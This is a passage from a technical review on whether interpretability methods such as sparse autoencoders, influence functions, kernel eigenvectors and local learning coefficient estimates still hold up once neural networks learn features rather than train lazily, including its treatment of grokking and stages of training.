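Training can also change a decoder direction considerably while keeping its cosine similarity with its random start at or above 0.8. A direction of length 1 can then have a learned component of up to 0.6 perpendicular to its start. That is large, since two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. Raising the minimum to 0.95 reduces the largest possible component to about 0.31. Explained variance then fell to 0.691, but one-latent probing and causal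 editing fell only to 0.637 and 0.681, so these two scores depend only weakly on how far the decoder directions have moved.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs train lazily. After 5% of training, one SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. An SAE could train this way even if the language model had learned rich features.

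### Evidence that some SAE features are real

Both sets of experiments leave open the possibility that SAEs find learned features. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture more from trained transformers than from random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods. The case for SAEs depends on whether their latents recur and whether the network uses them.

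Many SAE latents do not recur when only the random seed changes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features across seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement among 96 smaller SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs, and most latents had matches in either nearly all of them or almost none.

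The stable latents mattered more than the unstable ones. Because unstable latents were active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for each stable one. Removing the stable latents still damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much more. Explanations of stable latents more often mentioned phrases, while those of unstable latents more often mentioned word fragments. The unstable latents did reflect some structure in the activations, since different SAEs divided roughly the same low-dimensional region into different directions.

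Gerasimov and colleagues also report that SAEs on a random GPT-2 received high automated interpretability scores, but that their latents did not recur across seeds. Recurrence may therefore reveal a difference between learned and random features that those scores do not, although the evidence comes from one small model.

Intervening on activations can also show that a latent is more than an artifact of SAE training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025) studied latents that are active on a large share of tokens, which many researchers had suspected were artifacts. They removed from the activations the directions these latents used, then trained new SAEs on what remained. Few new dense latents appeared, which suggests that the original ones reflected something in the activations. Some tracked a token's position, and others related to parts of speech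 or the uncertainty of the model's next prediction.

An intervention shows that a network uses a direction, but not where the direction came from. In a lazy network, the output layer reads from nearly random features, so removing one can change the output even though training did not create it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites studies in which causal methods gave explanations for random networks, partly because different mechanisms can each produce the same behavior.

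### A theorem about sparse dictionaries under muP

If muP guaranteed that a network's function determined a unique sparse set of features, researchers would have more reason to expect a dictionary method to find them. *Feature Learning in Wide Neural Networks under μP* (Xodarev, 2025, revised 2026) claims a result of this kind for two-layer networks. Its dictionary entries, or atoms, are neurons, not SAE latents. At infinite width, a distribution over neurons replaces the list of neurons, and the network's output is the average contribution over that distribution.

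The first claim is that two distributions compute the same function only if they contain the same active neurons, apart from changes that don't affect a neuron's contribution, such as shifting scale between a ReLU neuron's input and output weights. However, the identifiability proof doesn't cover ReLU, because it assumes a smooth activation function that is not a polynomial and has a convergent power series around every point.

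The second claim is that, after long training, the active neurons reduce to a limited number of atoms. The limit depends on how many components of the target function are large compared with the noise in training. The claim requires noisy gradient descent, starting weights that cover the whole space, inputs without extreme values and a target that a limited number of neurons can approximate well.

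The first claim appears to be false as stated. Suppose every neuron in one network has the same input weights and an output weight a. A second network has the same input weights, but half its neurons have output weight a/2 and the other half 3a/2. The average output weight is a in both networks, so they compute the same function even though their weight distributions differ. The proof shows that the average contributions match and then treats the averages of their products as matching too, which does not follow.

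The second claim has a related difficulty because, as Xodarev notes, training noise spreads the neurons smoothly around each atom, so their distribution is not literally a finite set of points. Even a corrected theorem would describe which neurons can produce a given function, not whether an SAE trained on activations would recover them. It would therefore give no reason to trust SAE features more in a muP model than in one trained under SP.

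### Controls for learned features

The simplest control is to run the whole analysis on the same architecture at initialization, which shows how much of a result comes from the data and architecture alone. A second random copy with the trained model's weight sizes is a stricter control, because training also changes the size of the weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests further controls, including randomizing the weights in only one block and using checkpoints from partway through training. The single-block control could help locate where a feature arises.

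A random network cannot perform the task, so an experimenter also needs a lazily trained copy of the network. Both networks would start from the same weights and train on the same data, but the lazy copy would have a much larger output multiplier and a correspondingly lower learning rate, and its initial output would be subtracted. The experimenter would stop training both networks at the same loss and confirm that the hidden activations changed much less in the lazy copy. If SAE scores or probe accuracies were equally high in both networks, they would not be evidence of feature learning. Matching the loss may be possible only on small tasks, since lazy versions of large image networks failed to fit even their training data.

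To compare the two networks, the experimenter would then remove a candidate feature from each and measure the effect on the output, using random directions with equally large activations as a baseline. The strongest evidence for a learned feature would be a direction that recurs across SAE seeds, has a specific effect on the rich network's behavior, and has no close match in either the twin or the untrained network.

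No published study appears to have trained SAEs on matched lazy and rich networks. The closest experiments compare trained networks with random ones or measure other properties, such as feature dimensionality, at different output scales. Kunin and colleagues' modular arithmetic transformers would be a practical place to start because they are small and researchers can vary their output scale directly.

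## Do methods that treat a network as linear in its weights work once it learns features?

Probes and SAEs use a network's activations. Several other analyses use its gradients and treat the output as a linear function of the weights. In a lazy network this is nearly exact. If training minimizes squared error and the output starts at zero, an infinitely wide network under the NTK parametrization ends up computing

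f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y,

where X stands for the training inputs, y for their labels and K for the NTK. The kernel does not depend on the labels, so the output on x is a weighted sum of them. Changing one label by 1 changes the output by that label's weight, and anyone who wants to know how much each label contributed to an answer can read it off the formula.

In a rich network, the kernel changes in response to the data, so the formula with the starting kernel no longer holds. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, in numerical experiments, this kind of kernel regression did not adequately describe trained networks. Making a transformer wider may not fix this, since *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) reports that a simplified form of attention moves further from its NTK limit as the network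 widens.

Most attribution methods therefore expand around the weights at the end of training. These weights may be far from their starting values, but the expansion requires the trained model to be close to the model that other training data would have produced.

### Influence functions and TRAK

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if someone removed one training example and retrained. Let θ* be the weights that minimize the average loss over N examples. Without example zᵢ, the minimum lies at slightly different weights. The gradient of the remaining loss is zero there, and a first-order expansion of that condition around θ* gives

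Δθ ≈ (1/N) · H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ; θ*),

where L is the loss on one example and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Another first-order expansion converts the weight change into a change in the output on an input z:

Δf(z) ≈ ∇f(z; θ*)·Δθ.

Both steps drop terms that grow with the square of the weight change. The error is small for a simple model, such as a single number θ fitted by squared error to ten numbers that average 5. If one of the ten is 14, removing it lowers θ to 4, a change of −1. The formula gives −0.9, because H is 1, the gradient is 5 − 14 = −9, and N is 10.

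Neural networks violate the assumptions behind the formula. For example, if a network with two weights computes f = aw, doubling a and halving w leaves the output unchanged, so the loss is flat in one direction and H has no inverse. Practitioners usually fix this by adding a small constant to the diagonal of H. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the standard fixes change what the formula estimates, so it no longer approximates the effect of removing an example and retraining. The derivation also assumes that training has reached the minimum. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), researchers typically use the final weights even if the model has not fully converged.

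TRAK is a related method that Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, designed for large networks. It replaces the model with

f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*)·(θ − θ*),

which turns a classifier into logistic regression with the gradient at θ* as its input features. The inner products of these gradients form the empirical NTK at the end of training. TRAK compresses the gradients with a random projection, applies a standard formula for the effect of removing an example from logistic regression, and averages over a handful of trained models. Here θ stands for the weights of a model trained on different data. If that model learned different features, its gradients would differ too, and the approximation would miss the change.

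Park and colleagues tested attribution methods by retraining networks on random subsets of the data. Their linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, where 1 means the predictions rank the subsets perfectly and 0 means they do no better than chance. On image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and a BERT model trained on a language task, TRAK could match a method that fits its scores to thousands of retrained models, with 100 to 1,000 times less computation. Influence functions scored significantly lower. Park and colleagues did not make these networks lazy, so a linearization around the final weights can predict some effects of retraining even when one around the starting weights would fail.

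### How accuracy falls as training moves further

Sun and Valaee (2026), in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, tested influence functions at different distances from the linear regime. They rewrote the formula in terms of the empirical NTK, so that it has one unknown for each output on each training example instead of one for each weight. This version also works for infinitely wide networks, where it accurately estimated how removing half the training data changed the outputs on ten test images.

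They then trained a finite network, with two hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, to distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s, using a penalty of adjustable strength to keep the weights near their starting values. With a strong penalty, the network stayed close to its linearization and the influence estimates agreed well with retraining. Weakening the penalty improved the network's accuracy on new images but made the estimates unreliable. The penalty also makes the loss more convex and speeds up convergence, both of which help influence functions, so feature learning may account for only part of the decline in reliability.

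*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) studied a method called MAGIC, which differentiates the final loss back through every update of an actual training run instead of linearizing the network around one set of weights. It therefore accounts for changes in the kernel. It is still a first-order method, because it assumes the loss responds linearly to small changes in how much each training example counts.

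Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then tested them on problems that required adding before multiplying, an order missing from the training data. They scored blocks of training text, removed some of them and retrained:

| Model | Part of training | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 86 million parameters | Full run, two seeds | 0.22 and 0.17 |
| 86 million parameters | Short windows, 512 sequences per step | 0.90 to 0.99 |
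| 86 million parameters | 400-step window | −0.08 |
| 152 million parameters | Four 100-step windows | 0.86 to 0.99 |

In the smaller model, the windows with more steps also had smaller batches, so window length may not explain the whole drop.

Over the full run, the derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³ over 30,518 steps, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. The full-run results in the table come from a version that capped the derivative. This growth suggests that training was far from linear, because plain gradient descent at a stable learning rate does not amplify small differences in a linear model with a convex loss. However, the experiment varied how long training ran, not how much the features changed, so it does not show how much feature learning can occur before a first-order method fails.

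A simpler baseline took the dot product of the gradients of a training block and a test problem at a single checkpoint, which gives the effect of one plain gradient step under that checkpoint's kernel. Its LDS was close to zero even over windows where MAGIC did well. Screens that use gradient alignment to predict whether training data will pass on a trait rely on the same one-step calculation.

MAGIC's scores for individual blocks also applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimizer, the rankings of the same blocks correlated at between −0.01 and 0.09. Patterns across types of data were more stable. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the whole data set, and about equally overrepresented among the most harmful 5%. The model solved none of the 200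 test problems when all the worked examples were deleted, but 148 after random deletions of the same size. Findings about particular documents may therefore apply to only one training run, while findings about a type of document are more likely to hold in another.

Besides agreement with retraining, attribution methods can be tested on whether they find the relevant training examples. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, and checked whether three influence-function methods identified those sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the construction or fact, and the results varied with the method, the model's scale and the construction or fact tested. They also cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion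 parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

### Finding features in the final kernel

The empirical NTK can suggest candidate features even if it does not predict how training would have gone on other data. For one output and N inputs, it is an N × N matrix, and each of its eigenvectors assigns a number to every input, as a feature does. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the patterns across inputs that a gradient step changes most easily.

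The small network that learned from a three-neuron teacher shows why these patterns can contain learned features. The part of its kernel that comes from the output weights is proportional to

Σᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x) ReLU(wᵢ·x′).

At the start the wᵢ point in random directions, so in a wide network this sum depends only on the lengths of x and x′ and the angle between them. After rich training the wᵢ cluster around the teacher's directions u₁, u₂ and u₃, and the sum is approximately

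c₁ ReLU(u₁·x) ReLU(u₁·x′) + c₂ ReLU(u₂·x) ReLU(u₂·x′) + c₃ ReLU(u₃·x) ReLU(u₃·x′),

with constants c₁, c₂ and c₃. Over any set of inputs, this matrix has at most three nonzero eigenvalues, and the corresponding eigenvectors are combinations of the three teacher neurons' responses. The kernel contains the features because it depends on the final weights, whether or not it stayed constant on the way there.

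In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) tested this idea on networks outside the lazy regime. The first was a two-layer network that added pairs of numbers modulo 29. Earlier work had shown that such a network uses Fourier features, which are sine and cosine waves at 14 frequencies. Its first layer computes waves in the inputs a and b, and its second layer uses waves in a + b and a − b. Each of these four families of waves has 28 features, a sine and a cosine for each frequency.

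The leading eigenvalues formed two distinct blocks of 56, each large enough for two families of waves. The first block matched the waves in a and b, and the second matched those in a + b and a − b. A score of 28 means that a block contains a whole family. The first block scored 27.54 for the waves in a, the second scored 26.53 for the waves in a + b, and random directions scored about 1.8.

The first block existed before training. Its kernel contains the factor x·x′, which is zero unless two inputs share a number in the same position, and that pattern alone produces waves in a and b. Someone who looked only at the trained network would have wrongly concluded that training created this structure. The second block's match with the waves in a + b was weak at the start and grew during training, so it is better evidence of feature learning.

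Lin's second network was a one-layer transformer, which learns only a few frequencies, and these depend on the random seed. It learned two in the run that Lin analyzed. The leading eigenvectors of the kernels for individual layers recovered the waves at those frequencies, with scores of 3.86 to 3.97 out of 4, compared with about 0.14 for random directions.

For the third test, Lin used Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model, and 1,024 short passages from simple children's stories. The features were grammatical properties of the word that the model predicted next. Lin took 25 eigenvectors from each layer and compared them with the same number of principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a random passage with the property ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. These are five of the 14 properties:

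| Property of the predicted word | Best kernel eigenvector | Best principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Determiner | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |
| Infinitive | 1.000 | 0.983 |

The kernel did better on every property except third person. The choice of properties may have favored it, because the kernel uses gradients of the model's output and all the labels describe that output. The advantage may not extend to features that matter only in the middle of a computation. We also can't tell from the comparisons with chance and principal components how well the kernel of an untrained Gemma would score, and the first block in the addition network shows why a comparison with an untrained model matters. As Lin points out, the results are also correlational and do not show that changing one of these directions would change the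 model's behavior.

### Can a theory near the kernel limit explain feature learning?

Lin's interest in the kernel goes back to a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, under the username jylin04. The post recommended *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book by Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida, written with Boris Hanin. The book studies networks of finite width n and depth L under the NTK parametrization by expanding in the ratio L/n. The first term is the infinite-width network with its fixed kernel. The next is proportional to L/n and lets the kernel change, so it includes feature learning. With these two terms, the book derives a formula for the function a network has learned by the end of training.

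A commenter who worked on AI safety objected that the results concerned networks trained with a poor parametrization, and that muP networks learn features at any width. Roberts replied that the NTK parametrization was close to common practice, and that real networks have finite width and so learn features under either parametrization. Under the NTK parametrization, networks also learn features in the infinite limit if depth grows in proportion to width. Roberts described muP as strongly coupled, meaning that the later terms of the expansion are not small and the book's methods cannot produce a formula. A safety researcher trying to interpret networks might therefore be better off without muP.

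The commenter answered that predictability grows with "how much I'm crippling its learning capabilities," because the expansion becomes more accurate as the network approaches the kernel limit, where the network does less of the learning that safety researchers worry about.

In his first reply, Roberts also announced a paper in which Yaida describes a family of parametrizations, running from NTK to muP, that can all learn features if depth grows suitably with width. Karkada's results suggest how fast depth has to grow. In his range, the square of the relative change in activations is n^(2r−1), where n is the width and r runs from 0 for NTK to 1/2 for muP. If each layer adds about this much to the change in the kernel, L layers add about L · n^(2r−1), which stays constant when L grows as n^(1−2r). If the network becomes 100 times wider, its depth has to grow 100-fold for r = 0 and 10-fold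 for r = 1/4, but can stay the same for r = 1/2. The results for r = 0 and r = 1/2 match what Roberts and Yaida said about NTK and muP.

### The estimate for GPT-3

In a later joint reply, Roberts and Yaida said that many practical networks, including GPT-3, perform well with a small depth-to-width ratio, and that the error from dropping later terms is of order (L/n)². GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so L/n is about 0.008 and its square about 0.00006. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as depth and width in a transformer:

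| Way of counting in GPT-3 | L/n | (L/n)² |
|---|---|---|
| 96 blocks, width 12,288 | 0.008 | 0.00006 |
| 384 weight matrices (four in sequence per block), width 12,288 | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| 96 blocks, width 128 of one attention head | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The squared ratio indicates how the dropped terms scale, but their size also depends on coefficients that the ratio omits. The ratio also does not account for errors from applying a theory of simple networks under the NTK parametrization to a transformer with attention, normalization and Adam. According to Seleznova's thesis on the limits of the NTK regime, the random initialization settings also help determine whether a fully connected network is in that regime, so the ratio alone is not enough to tell.

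Feature learning in this theory is a correction of order L/n. If its coefficients are close to 1, GPT-3's kernel would change by only about 0.8% during training, and the network would be almost lazy. If they are large enough to produce substantial feature learning, the next term's coefficients may be large too, and the error could be much greater than 0.00006. A small L/n therefore does not show that the expansion describes the features GPT-3 learned.

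### How the two sides have held up

Roberts was partly right that the NTK parametrization is close to practice. It has the same starting weights as SP, which is still common. But Haas and colleagues showed that practical learning rates are often high enough to keep wide SP networks out of the lazy regime. Weight decay is another difference between theory and practice, because it gradually removes the starting weights around which the theory expands.

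Roberts and Yaida's claim that good networks have a small depth-to-width ratio has held up better. In Dey and colleagues' tests, the best shape had 32 layers and a width of 1,984 (a ratio of 0.016), while a model with a ratio of 0.22 did worse. But these networks followed muP's rules for width, under which a small ratio does not make training lazy.

The commenter's objection to the NTK parametrization has experimental support. In the Kempner Institute's *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, widening a network increased its test loss under the NTK parametrization but improved performance under muP. The experiment held the other settings fixed, so it does not test Roberts and Yaida's proposal to increase depth along with width. At practical learning rates, Haas and colleagues found that only the first layer of a very wide SP network stops learning, so the commenter went too far in suggesting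 that every layer before the last does.

It is also less clear now that muP makes networks harder to interpret. Researchers have used other methods to obtain results about its infinite-width limit, such as Yang and Hu's word vectors and the convergence proof by Chen and colleagues. Lin recovered features from trained networks experimentally, without a formula for how training produced them. Such a formula would not necessarily make a network readable. As jylin04 noted in the original post, the number of effective features in the book's theory grows with the number of weights, which is 175 billion for GPT-3.

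## Do the stages seen during training depend on the regime?

Developmental studies save a model at many points in training and look for sudden changes, such as a jump in accuracy or a new circuit. Safety researchers hope these changes will show when a model acquires an ability. Some of the changes come from the task, but others depend on the size of the network's weights and output at the start of training, so an experimenter can delay or remove them without changing the data.

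### Grokking as a late switch from lazy to rich

Grokking, the delayed jump in test accuracy, is the best-studied case. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that the network first fits the data with its initial features, as a lazy network would, and learns new ones later. They give three conditions:

- The initial kernel suits the task badly, meaning that its leading eigenvectors do not line up with the labels.
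- The training set is large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but not so large that training and test loss fall together.
- The network starts out lazy, so its features do not change immediately.

Their main example is a regression task. Each input x has D random coordinates, and the target is ½(β·x)², which depends on a single direction β. The network has N neurons with output weights fixed at 1:

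f(x) = (α/N) · Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h².

Here α is the output multiplier from lazy training, and ε controls how strongly the neurons respond to squares. When the network is wide and the wᵢ are still random, its kernel is approximately

K(x, x′) = x·x′ + ε²(x·x′)².

A model with a fixed kernel learns each eigenfunction at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue. Linear functions of the input have eigenvalue 1/D, while the quadratic ones that identify β have 2ε²/D². With D = 100 and ε = 1, the model learns the linear functions 50 times faster. The linear functions don't help predict a quadratic target, but the network can use them to fit a limited number of training points, so the test loss rises at first. Later the weight vectors turn toward β, the linear part shrinks, and the test loss falls. Kumar and colleagues confirmed this order by splitting the test loss into parts.

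A fixed kernel needs about D² examples for this task, whereas a network that learns features needs about D, so for D = 100 grokking is possible between roughly 100 and 10,000 examples. In one set of runs, the network never generalized with 50 examples, grokked with 120, and generalized without delay with 500.

Kumar and colleagues used plain gradient descent without weight decay. They subtracted the initial output and divided the learning rate by α² to keep training speeds comparable. Raising α lengthened the delay, and lowering it removed the delay. At very large α, the network stayed lazy and its final test loss was poor. In a two-layer network, larger starting weights had the same effect as raising α. The effect depended on σ²α, where σ is the scale of the starting weights, so doubling the weights was like quadrupling α.

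The fit between the task and the initial features mattered too. Lowering ε made the initial kernel less suited to the task and lengthened the delay, but it also lowered the final test loss because the network had to learn better features. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues used eigenvectors of the initial kernel as labels. The network generalized immediately on the first eigenvector, grokked on the 70th and never generalized on the 100th.

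The output scale α also controlled grokking in more familiar settings. Earlier researchers had produced grokking on MNIST by enlarging the starting weights. Kumar and colleagues kept those weights but lowered α, and the delay disappeared at α = 0.0001. They also tested a one-layer transformer that learns modular addition through a circuit other researchers had already worked out. Although this transformer uses attention, AdamW and cross-entropy, its delay almost disappeared at α = 0.15. Someone who studied it only at its default scale would have seen a sharp stage that neither the task nor the architecture requires.

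### Delays that do not need a change of regime

Weight decay can produce a similar delay through a different mechanism. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) analyzes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on a loss with a small decay coefficient λ. It proves that training separates into two phases as λ approaches zero. First the weights behave as if there were no decay and settle on a set of solutions that fit the data. After a time of about 1/λ, they drift along this set toward solutions with smaller weights.

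A linear model with two weights shows both phases. Its only training example requires w₁ + w₂ = 2, and the weights start at (4, 0). Without weight decay, gradient flow on the loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² moves the weights to (3, −1), the nearest point that fits. With weight decay λ = 0.001, they get close to that point within a few units of time, then drift toward (1, 1), the solution with the smallest norm. On a test input where the output depends only on w₁ and the correct answer is 1, the model outputs about 3 soon after it fits the training example, about 2 at time 693, and about 1.1 at time 3,000. The test error falls long after the training error, although the model is linear and has no features to learn.

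Boursier and colleagues saw the same pattern when they filled in a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 from half its entries. The training loss dropped by time 1, the unnecessary singular values began to shrink around time 100, and gradient descent had recovered the matrix by about time 10,000. The theorem guarantees smaller weights but not a lower test loss. It doesn't cover ReLU networks, because they are not smooth, or classifiers that separate their training data perfectly, because their weights grow without bound if there is no weight decay.

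The two accounts conflict on whether grokking can occur in regression without weight decay. Boursier and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, it cannot, but Kumar and colleagues report that it does. The disagreement may be partly about definitions. Under squared error, a network that fits its training data perfectly has zero gradient and stops changing. Kumar and colleagues' networks fitted their data only imperfectly in the first phase, so the remaining error could still drive feature learning.

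Kumar and colleagues think weight decay pushes a network out of the lazy regime. In one experiment, a network with α = 0.5 and a decay coefficient of 1 generalized only after a long delay. Raising the coefficient to 5 removed the delay, and raising α to 1.4 brought it back. But the modular addition transformer moved away from its linearization early in training, well before it generalized, so they call the switch from lazy to rich a sufficient but not necessary mechanism for delayed generalization.

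The learning rate also matters, and not only at the start of training. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) study the effective learning rate, which for Adam is the learning rate divided by the size of the weights. They trained a transformer with one attention block on addition modulo 117, using 20% of the possible pairs. The model typically fitted its training data within the first thousand of a million steps. Raising the effective learning rate could trigger grokking at any point in training, and the rates that triggered it also made the features change faster. The timing of a stage can therefore depend on the learning-rate schedule as well as the starting scale, which affected time to generalization in the experiments by Kunin and colleagues.

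### Plateaus and jumps from a small start

Very small starting weights remove the lazy phase but can create stages of their own. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First*, explain this with a network that multiplies each input xᵢ by two weights, aᵢ and bᵢ, and adds up the results. The gradient for aᵢ is proportional to bᵢ and the reverse, so when both are tiny, both learn slowly. As they grow, they speed each other up. If they start equal and the correct product is Sᵢ, gradient flow gives

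aᵢbᵢ / Sᵢ = 1 / (1 + (Sᵢ/p₀ − 1) · exp(−2Sᵢvᵢt)),

where p₀ is the product at the start, vᵢ is the average of xᵢ² and t is time. The curve is S-shaped, with a wait followed by a quick rise. For two features with S = 1, the formula gives these times:

| Starting product p₀ | Feature | 10% learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | v = 1 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| 0.000001 | v = 1/4 | 23.2 | 32.0 |
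| 0.1 | v = 1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | v = 1/4 | 0 | 8.8 |

From the small start, the loss drops, stays nearly flat from about time 8 to time 23, and drops again. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle learning, because during each plateau the weights are near a saddle point, where the gradient almost vanishes although the loss can still fall in some direction. From the larger start, the network learns both features at the same time, without a plateau. The starting scale therefore determines whether there is a plateau, but the feature with the larger v finishes first either way because the order comes from the data.

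The stages also depend on the relative size of the weights in different layers. In the deep linear networks that *From Lazy to Rich* analyzes, balanced layers give step-like curves, while strongly unbalanced ones give smooth exponential curves in which the network treats all features equally. According to Nam and colleagues, balanced layers can produce step-like curves even when the weights are large.

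Some evidence from nonlinear networks supports this account. Nam and colleagues describe a two-layer ReLU network that learned many parity tasks (deciding whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones), some much more common in the data than others. A model with the same S-shaped curves, calibrated only on the first task, closely predicted when the network learned the others. The model is given each task as a ready-made feature, so it explains when the network learns each task but not how the network builds the feature. Nam and colleagues also cite a proposal that the smooth scaling curves of language models are the sum of many such jumps. If so, individual abilities could change suddenly while the overall loss falls smoothly.

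### The local learning coefficient and its estimator

Researchers use the local learning coefficient (LLC) to find stages of training that are not visible in the loss. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) define it by the volume V(ε) of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. In the simplest case, V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ for small ε, and the exponent λ is the LLC. For L(w) = w²/2, the weights within ε of the minimum loss form an interval of length 2√(2ε), so λ = 1/2. For L(w) = w⁴, the length is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. A lower LLC means more of the nearby weights are almost as good as the minimum. If the loss curves upward in all d directions, λ is d/2, and flat or nearly flat directions reduce it.

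A smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged. Near the minimum, it scales volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, which does not affect the volume-scaling exponent that the LLC measures. Moving a multiplier into or out of the weights of a fixed network is such a change, so the network's true LLC is the same in SP and NTK form. However, training can reach different solutions in the two forms, and those solutions may have different LLCs.

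Nobody can compute the exponent directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights w near the trained weights w* with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

and estimate the LLC as

λ̂ = nβ · (average of L(w) over the samples − L(w*)).

Here n is the number of training examples, not the width, and β is usually 1/log n. The localization strength γ keeps the samples close to w* by penalizing distance in the units of the weights, so the estimate depends on the coordinates.

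Take L(w) = w²/2 with nβ = 100 and γ = 100. The samples follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(100 + 100) = 0.005, so the average loss is 0.0025 and the estimate is 100 × 0.0025 = 0.25, half the true value. Now write w = 10u. The loss becomes 50u², the variance of u is 1/(10,000 + 100), and the estimate is 100 × 50/10,100, or about 0.495. The table adds a change in the other direction and a smaller γ:

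| Coordinates | Loss | True LLC | Estimate, γ = 100 | Estimate, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | w²/2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.495 |
| w = 10u | 50u² | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.500 |
| w = u/10 | u²/200 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

The stored weights in the last two rows differ by a factor of 100. Hidden weights in SP and NTK form differ by the same factor at width n = 10,000, because SP stores weights of size 1/√n and the NTK form stores weights of size 1. With γ held fixed, the same network could appear far simpler in one form than in the other.

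Lowering γ reduces this error but lets the samples move into regions of lower loss, which can make the estimate negative. Lau and colleagues recommend values from 1 to 10, although they used 100 for a small language model. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses 0.01 with nβ = 30. Lau and colleagues also tested rescaling directly, by multiplying one layer of a ReLU network and dividing its neighbor by the same factor. The estimate stayed the same over eight orders of magnitude, but only after they set each layer's step size by hand to cancel the rescaling.

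### What LLC curves show across models

The sampler also needs new settings for each model size. Lau and colleagues got accurate estimates for deep linear networks, whose true coefficients can be calculated, with up to 100 million parameters, but they had to reduce the step size from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the smallest networks to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the largest. They suggest that muP might let these settings transfer between sizes, as it does for learning rates. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) describes settings that were fixed on one model and failed on another. *From Global to Local* (2025) says that the convergence guarantees for this kind of sampler rest on assumptions that probably do not hold for neural networks.

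Comparisons between checkpoints are more reliable than absolute values. According to *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), the estimator is valid for ranking critical points by their degeneracy, but getting the correct value can be difficult, and a badly chosen step size can make the sampler jump to another phase. The definition covers only minima, but researchers who track stages also use the estimator at other points. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), for example, applies it throughout training.

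Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, tracked the LLC in two-layer networks with squared activations as the networks grokked addition modulo a prime p. With p = 53 and 1,024 neurons, the LLC averaged over 100 seeds rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen sums improved, even though they estimated it from training data alone. When they varied the width, the final LLC grew in proportion to it, although networks of every width generalized. A higher LLC in a wider model therefore does not mean that the model is at an earlier stage.

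Their formulas do not readily explain the measured drop in the LLC. For K neurons, the LLC should be at most pK/2 in the lazy phase and K(3p − 1)/2 in the feature-learning phase. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, it would rise from at most 27,136 before the transition to 80,896 after it. Cullen and colleagues note that a solution using only some of the neurons would have a lower LLC. By their formula, the LLC would fall below even the upper limit for the lazy phase only if fewer than about a third of the neurons remained distinct and active. The lazy formula also treats the first layer as frozen, whereas the estimator perturbs every weight.

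No published LLC study appears to vary the initialization scale or compare SP with muP on the same task. The closest evidence concerns the optimizer. In image networks, Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the LLC. *Measuring Dead Directions* reports that the LLC of a single block differed thirtyfold between SGD and AdamW solutions, although weight decay also differed. muP changes learning rates layer by layer, so it could plausibly shift an LLC curve too.

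### From a small model to a large pretraining run

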